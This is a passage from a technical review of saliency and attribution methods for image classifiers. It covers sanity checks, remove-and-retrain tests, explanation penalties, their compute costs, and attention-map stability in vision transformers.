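*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) supports part of this. If a map changes much more than the model's output does within a neighbourhood, the map must predict the effects of image changes badly somewhere in that neighbourhood. Instability can therefore count against a map more than stability counts in its favour, as the fixed picture in the table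 shows.

The defence needs evidence that the map predicts what the new classifier does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, within some tolerance, and requires the model's training to have covered those interventions. For images, an intervention might be blacking out a region. A classifier that never saw blacked-out regions in training may respond to them in ways unrelated to how it handles whole photographs.

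### Does the map depend on the model at all?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that any attribution method should pass. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The maps should differ, because a network can memorise shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy but does no better than chance on new images.

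Input gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarse map computed from a late convolutional layer, passed the randomization test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar images. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which ReLU units are active around it. That pattern changes at edges, so edges appear in the map whether or not the network has learned anything. Training can also produce edge-like maps, as Joo and colleagues found when their cosine penalty was too strong.

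The result for IG matters more for attribution robustness. After several blocks of an ImageNet network were randomised, its IG map still showed the outline of a bird. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but dropped to about zero when they were kept. IG is roughly the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, the usual test of IG robustness, also ignores the signs, and it compares the maps of two nearly identical images. Some of the measured stability may therefore come from the image, especially on MNIST, where every black pixel scores zero.

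*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the data. On redesigned tasks with several objects in each picture, Guided Backprop also passed. These checks can only rule out an attribution method. The gradient of a penalised network still depends on its weights, so it can pass the checks whether or not the penalty made the map more truthful.

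### The same predictions with a different map

A gradient map can depend on the weights and still describe something other than the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding any function $q(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities alone:

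$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+q(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+q(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad \nabla_x\big(f_i(x)+q(x)\big) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x q(x)$$

Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged but shifts every logit's gradient map by $\nabla_x q$. For instance, suppose class A has score $x_1$ and class B has score 0.3. Adding $x_2$ to both changes the gradient for class A from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, although the prediction still does not depend on the second pixel. Both maps are constant across inputs, so a penalty on curvature or on changes in the map would not distinguish them.

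Gradients of the loss or of a class probability don't have this ambiguity. The IG penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues uses the loss, and R2ET uses the probability. ART uses class scores, as do most of the maps people look at.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look meaningful in practice because they describe what images of a class look like. If the exponential of a logit is read as an unnormalised probability density over images, the logit's gradient shows how to make an image more typical of the class. They trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, one with a penalty on the size of the gradient, then started from random noise and followed each network's gradients towards a class. A separately trained classifier recognised 80% of the resulting images from the penalised network and 59% of those from the ordinary one. On this view, a clean gradient map may show where a typical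 dog's features are without showing what made the classifier choose "dog" over "wolf".

### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

In a deletion test, a network may fail on a masked image simply because it was not trained on masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.5%.

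Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.

If a map correctly identifies the informative pixels, removing them should greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet and two other datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, IG or Guided Backprop lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less. SmoothGrad did not help, although its maps look cleaner. Two related methods, which average squared gradients or take the variance of the gradients, did far better than random selection.

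ROAR has its own problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if the mask traces a bird, the bird's outline remains in the image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of the map, a property that smoothness penalties are designed to change.

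A more basic objection is that the test measures a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose pixel 1 (the background) and pixel 2 (the object) each predict the label perfectly, and the classifier $x_1$ uses only pixel 1. Its map $(1,0)$ is correct. But if a tester removes pixel 1 and retrains, the new network learns from pixel 2 and accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that select their inputs, for example through a 1-norm penalty, and say that the tester must mask the ignored inputs before retraining. Sparsity penalties on attribution maps also push a network toward selecting its inputs, but the ignored pixels vary from photograph to photograph, which makes the masking hard to apply.

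Deleting pixels without retraining tests the original network, but the results depend on the colour that replaces them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed substantially with the replacement. In breast MRI, Poolpol and colleagues found that the order of their two best methods also depended on the replacement. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), which tested ordinary and robustly trained networks, the methods that did best on deletion could do worst on insertion.

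As with Joo and colleagues' insertion scores, a comparison of two networks also reflects how well each tolerates missing pixels. When Srinivas and Fleuret masked the lowest-scored pixels, the network with the gradient penalty kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one. To control for tolerance, they then used the maps from both networks to mask images for the ordinary network alone. The penalised network's maps still did better, so its tolerance for missing pixels cannot be the whole explanation. But the ordinary network therefore kept more accuracy with another network's maps than with its own. Maps may score well on this test partly because they locate the object, which is useful to almost any classifier.

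*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a deletion score for comparing networks that keeps the masked images within the networks' training distribution. It found a trade-off between this score and accuracy.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, introduced DiffROAR, the retraining test that Gong and colleagues later applied to their sparse maps. When each image keeps $k$% of its pixels, the score is

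$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For naturally trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Small fully connected networks did better on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST they were mostly no better than random. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four data sets, and larger training budgets raised the scores.

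DiffROAR also depends on training new networks, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. Natural and adversarial training both gave 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost no predictions. Even so, the naturally trained networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

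When the digit was always at the top, natural training also gave gradients that highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the original fault feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their model, the signal appears in one of several blocks, but the gradient is equally large in all of them.

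The leaked gradient may correctly show that the output is sensitive to the empty block, since drawing part of a digit there could well change it, but it misrepresents what determined this prediction. A linear classifier on the same simplified data has the same gradient for every image, so its map is perfectly stable but can never show where the signal is. Adversarial training corrected the leakage in the experiments, which is better evidence for a training-based remedy than cleaner pictures would be. The evidence on photographs is more mixed, and the removal scores in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* improved for only some combinations of data set and map.

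### Recent tests of penalised networks

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested a penalty that uses no target maps. The penalty, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), trains the network so that when an image is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map flips or crops in the same way. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients.

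| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point of the map lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results on whether they became more faithful. Insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which could mean that the CGC network stays more confident when part of the image is missing. The differences are also no larger than the variation between groups of patients. A map centred on the tumour isn't necessarily more faithful here, because earlier research predicted the tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues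 also did not measure how consistently the maps followed the flips and crops, which is the property CGC trains for.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that consistent Grad-CAM maps do not necessarily mean a consistent decision process. They instead build the map from the network's responses, dividing the image into regions and adding them one at a time. They choose the regions that best support the prediction when shown alone and weaken it most when removed, and stop once the chosen regions give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then train the network to favour the corresponding regions in a flipped image.

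For a ViT on ImageNet-100, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the insertion score improved by 52% and the deletion score by 62%, while accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points. Greater tolerance for missing pixels can't explain these gains, since it would have made the deletion score worse. However, the training rewards almost the same thing that insertion and deletion measure. Accuracy on transformed images from the full ImageNet is a more independent measure, and it rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a newer convolutional network.

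### When the map is both target and test

The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires the overlap between training and testing in Jiao and colleagues' experiment, because a network's responses to an intervention are meaningful only if it was trained on that intervention. The network does respond to missing regions more closely to how its map predicts, but a good score on the trained intervention may not carry over to others, such as blurring a region or replacing the background.

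*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that faithfulness benchmarks for text models can give near-perfect scores even when the explanations have not improved. Training can also make a model's explanations misleading. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives some reason for optimism, because explanations that its search optimised for one pair of removal measures still ranked competitively on most others. That search chose explanations for a fixed model, whereas an explanation penalty also changes the model.

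A developer who penalises gradient maps can no longer use the same maps as independent evidence that the classifier has improved. Dembinsky and colleagues include a check that needs no map: they measure the network's accuracy on images containing only the object and subtract its accuracy on images containing only the shortcut. A positive difference means the network classifies more accurately from the object than from the shortcut. The check requires images in which someone can separate the two, which is easy with pasted pictures of clothing and much harder with an MRI scan. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that neither better robustness to shortcuts nor more plausible maps reliably came with higher scores on removal tests.

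## What do these methods cost, and do they work on transformers?

Most of the networks in the experiments so far were small, and many were convolutional. A developer of a large image model needs to know how much an explanation penalty slows training and whether the results hold for vision transformers.

### Where the computation goes

An ordinary training step runs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its derivative with respect to the weights. An inner attack adds a forward and a backward pass for every step of its search. A penalty on the input gradient needs double backpropagation, which differentiates through both the forward pass and the backward pass that computed the gradient, so the intermediate results of both must stay in memory.

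Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed these steps for a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, on eight GPUs:

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 8 | 2.94 |

Integrated gradients (IG) penalties take much more compute, because an inner attack repeats the whole path estimate at every step. On MNIST, Chen, Wu and colleagues' penalty needed about eleven times as many gradients as adversarial training.

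Finite differences avoid differentiating a gradient by estimating the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a short step. Training then needs only ordinary derivatives with respect to the weights. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used this method to train ImageNet classifiers with a gradient penalty in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs.

### Seven training methods under the same test

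Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour compared costs and benefits directly in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNette. Their sensitivity score comes from an attack that tries to maximise

$$\left\| \frac{A(x)}{\|A(x)\|_2} - \frac{A(x')}{\|A(x')\|_2} \right\|_2 = 2\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

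where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps. The attack also subtracts a small penalty for changing the network's output. The score is 0 if the map keeps its direction, and about 1.41 if it reverses from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The table gives averages for gradient maps, with the standard deviation after each ResNet-50 score.

| Training | Passes per step | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
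|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, small learning rate | 1 forward, 1 backward | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 1 forward, 1 backward | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 1 forward, 1 backward | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 59% | 0.06 |
| "Explicit curvature" penalty | 1 forward, 2 backward | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial, one attack step | 2 forward, 2 backward | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68% | 0.08 |
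| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 2 forward, 2 backward | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Natural, large learning rate | 1 forward, 1 backward | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights rather than the image, in the direction that most increases the loss. The explicit curvature penalty is Drucker and LeCun's penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, and despite its name it contains no Hessian. It can still reduce curvature, because within a linear piece of the network the loss Hessian is built from the gradients of the logits.

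This penalty gave the highest accuracy on both networks, but Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate that it takes about four times as much compute as natural training. The Swin timings suggest a factor of two and a half for a similar penalty, so the factor depends on the network and the implementation. None of the seven methods compares attribution maps during training, and the table doesn't show how the IG penalty, ART or R2ET would perform.

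The lowest sensitivity belongs to the ResNet-50 that fell to chance accuracy when smooth activations replaced ReLU after training.

### How a large learning rate could steady the maps

The last row is the most useful result for a developer. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 (from an angle of about 36 degrees to 6) without a penalty or extra passes.

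Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 \lambda w^2$ for a single weight $w$, so $\lambda$ is the curvature with respect to that weight. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ by $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training can't settle there. This limit on $\lambda$, called the edge of stability, is 400 when $\eta = 0.005$ and 4 when $\eta = 0.5$. A large learning rate therefore restricts training to solutions where the loss curves gently as the weights change.

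Attribution robustness depends on curvature with respect to the pixels, so the argument needs a second step. A network with one weight and one pixel, $f = h(wx)$, shows the connection:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = x\,h'(wx), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = w\,h'(wx), \qquad \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^2 = \frac{w^2}{x^2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

If the output responds weakly to the weight, it also responds weakly to the pixel, unless the weight is large compared with the pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier theorems to get a similar bound for deep networks, where the largest input curvature is at most about $2/(c\,\eta)$. The factor $c$ depends on the size of each layer's input relative to the size of the layer's weights and to how strongly that input responds to the pixels.

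The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate, close to convergence, and a twice-differentiable loss. It also assumes that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, which the researchers checked on a three-layer MNIST network. It doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The experiments didn't fully meet these assumptions, because the learning rate decayed during training and the ReLU networks weren't twice-differentiable everywhere.

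The argument also has a gap. A higher learning rate lowers the upper bound on curvature, but the actual curvature could still rise while staying below that bound. This would happen if the distance between the curvature and its bound shrank by more than the bound fell. According to the proof, this distance does shrink as the learning rate rises, but the proof sets no limit on how much. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the effect than the theorem.

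### Weaknesses of the comparison

The scores vary widely between images. For the ResNet-50, the standard deviation was almost as large as the average with a small learning rate and more than twice the average with a large one. An average over 500 images can still show a clear difference, but a low average doesn't mean that every map is stable.

The attack was also weak. It used ten steps and limited the Euclidean length of the alteration to 1 on standardised images, which is less than one grey level per value if the change is spread evenly. It followed the second derivatives of the log-probability, which miss the abrupt changes in slope at a ReLU network's kinks. For four of the seven ResNet-50 networks, gradient maps changed more under random noise than under the attack. One of the four was the network with a large learning rate (0.15 under noise against 0.10 under attack). Unless the noise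 was larger than the attack's size limit, the attack missed alterations that would have changed the maps more.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the alternatives. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the baseline learning rate low enough for every method to train, then tuned each penalty at or near that rate. The large learning rate also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by six points, so the baseline rate was probably too low for good natural training. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 used a budget of 0.0001, a small fraction of a grey level, so its score is weak evidence of how adversarial training performs at the usual strength.

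The large learning rate did less well on CIFAR-10. It lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-18's gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised that of its IG maps from 0.11 to 0.14. Adversarial training did better on both, with sensitivities of 0.18 and 0.07. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not run tests on full ImageNet or pretrained transformers.

The transformer needed a modified recipe because a single large learning rate made training diverge. Its final classification layer had the highest curvature, so the modified recipe trained that layer at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the network. Sensitivity then fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but the baseline was a transformer with ReLU, which is unusual. With GELU, the smooth activation that vision transformers normally have, sensitivity was already 0.07 at the small learning rate, though accuracy was lower. It isn't clear how much a large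 learning rate would help an ordinary vision transformer.

### Attention maps respond differently

Many users of transformers look at attention maps instead of gradients. In each layer, every image patch collects information from the other patches, and the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that patch $i$ takes from patch $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the two patches match, and the softmax makes each patch's weights sum to 1. An attention map may show the last layer's weights, average the weights over layers, or multiply the layers' attention matrices together, a method called rollout. None of these maps is a derivative of the output, so low curvature doesn't directly limit how much they change.

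Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of attention patterns to entropy, which is highest when a patch attends to all others equally. If there are two patches and neither weight can exceed 0.6, the two most different patterns are $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, a Euclidean distance of 0.28. If the weights can take any values, an attack could change $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. A large learning rate tends to produce larger match scores and so more concentrated attention, which an attack could change more. The proof only limits the distance between possible patterns, and doesn't show that an attack can reach them.

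To test the role of normalisation, they replaced the softmax with $a_{ij} = \phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors the layer compares and $\phi$ applies GELU to each entry. The weights no longer have to sum to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of ViT-B/16 attention maps on ImageNette at the small and large learning rates.

| Attention map | Softmax, small | Softmax, large | Unnormalised, small | Unnormalised, large |
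|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made none of the five maps more stable and made rollout almost three times as sensitive. Without normalisation, it improved three maps, left one unchanged and made one worse, relative to the unnormalised network's own small-learning-rate baseline. Compared with the ordinary softmax network at a small learning rate, the unnormalised network at a large learning rate had a more stable map only for attention flow, which treats the layers as a network of pipes and measures how much can pass through.

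The softmax network's stability may not mean much, though, because its maps contained hardly any information that could change. At the small learning rate, its average entropy was 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, so each patch attended almost equally to every other patch.

Softmax doesn't always prevent an improvement. One-step adversarial training slightly lowered the sensitivity of four of the five softmax maps on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of a small transformer's last-layer maps from 0.91 to 0.00. Dropping the softmax has practical drawbacks. The benefit appeared with GELU but not with similar functions such as softplus, and a developer can't reuse weights pretrained with softmax attention.

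### A gradient penalty on a pretrained transformer

Gradient penalties may suit modern transformers better than older experiments with ReLU networks suggested. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet and penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient. The robust accuracy below was measured under strong attacks on the predicted label, with a budget of four grey levels.

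| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty reached over 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long per batch. A full run still took about a week on eight GPUs.

The penalty seems to have worked on the transformer because of its smooth activations. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a pretrained ResNet-50 with ReLU, ordinary accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely improved. After they replaced ReLU with GELU and fine-tuned the network, the penalty gave nearly the same results as adversarial training. The penalised transformer's gradients also followed the edges in the photographs. However, the attacks targeted only its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether its attribution maps are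 stable.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers often reuse a large pretrained network by freezing it and training a new classification layer on top. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that the loss used to train this layer can greatly change the attribution maps, even though the layer contains less than a tenth of the network's weights.

The cause is the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret found in softmax. Adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights shifts all the logits equally, which can change the maps but not the predictions. In one example, two last layers with identical predictions placed 65.7% and 11.9% of their positive attribution on the correct photograph in a grid of photographs from different classes.

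Binary cross-entropy removes this ambiguity by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and a wrong class has −2. If both rise by 5, the wrong class's part of the loss increases from 0.13 to 3.05, because the network now gives both classes a high probability.

Gairola and colleagues trained both versions on the same frozen networks and made attribution maps with LRP. With ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the share of attribution on the right photograph from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a vision-language model, and from 52% to 92% for DINO, which was pretrained without labels. For three pretrained ViT-B/16 networks, the switch improved localisation by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points with three attribution methods designed for transformers, and changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

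Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the image improved consistently only in B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to be easier to explain. The experiments measured where the attribution fell, how compact it was, and how predictions responded to deleted pixels, but not whether the maps resist attack. Binary cross-entropy can therefore make maps more specific to a class with little extra computation, but its effect on attribution robustness is unknown.

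### Changing the explanation instead of the classifier

A developer can avoid retraining altogether by smoothing the explanation, as SmoothGrad does, but the extra computation then comes with each explanation. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called ERIG that follows the same path as IG but shares out the output change differently. At each step along the path, it gives pixel $i$ the share

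$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. A very small $\tau$ gives nearly everything to the pixel with the largest gradient, while a very large one gives every pixel the same share. The researchers chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment. Each step took 1.98 milliseconds, compared with 1.59 for IG.

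ERIG was tested on pretrained ImageNet networks, including three transformers. The table gives the largest relative change in the attribution map when the image is randomly altered, divided by the relative change in the image. Lower values are better.

| Network | IG | SmoothGrad | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 (transformer) | 134.2 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
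| DeiT3 (transformer) | 42.1 | 40.3 | 0.8 |

ERIG also did much better than IG under an attack that left the predicted class unchanged, scoring 1.9 against 77.7 on DeiT3 (lower is better). On ViT-Base, its insertion score was 0.69, against 0.54 for IG and 0.37 for SmoothGrad. All the maps came from the same network, so differences between networks in tolerance for missing pixels can't explain the gap. However, an older method that uses squared gradients without the softmax also scored 0.69.

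Myana and colleagues report improvements over IG of up to four orders of magnitude, but they measure absolute change, which also falls when a map's values are smaller. Measures of relative change have a similar weakness, because spreading attribution across every pixel makes two maps look more alike even if their pixel rankings differ.

The two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ illustrates the problem. With a black baseline and $\tau = 3$, ERIG gives the original image the map $(0.30, 0.21)$ and the altered image $(0.21, 0.30)$. The 1-norm of the change is 0.17, compared with 1.02 for IG. But the order of the two pixels still reverses, so the top-1 intersection is 0 and Kendall's tau is −1, the same as for IG. ERIG also assigns 0.21 to the second pixel of the original image, although blacking out that pixel would not change the score.
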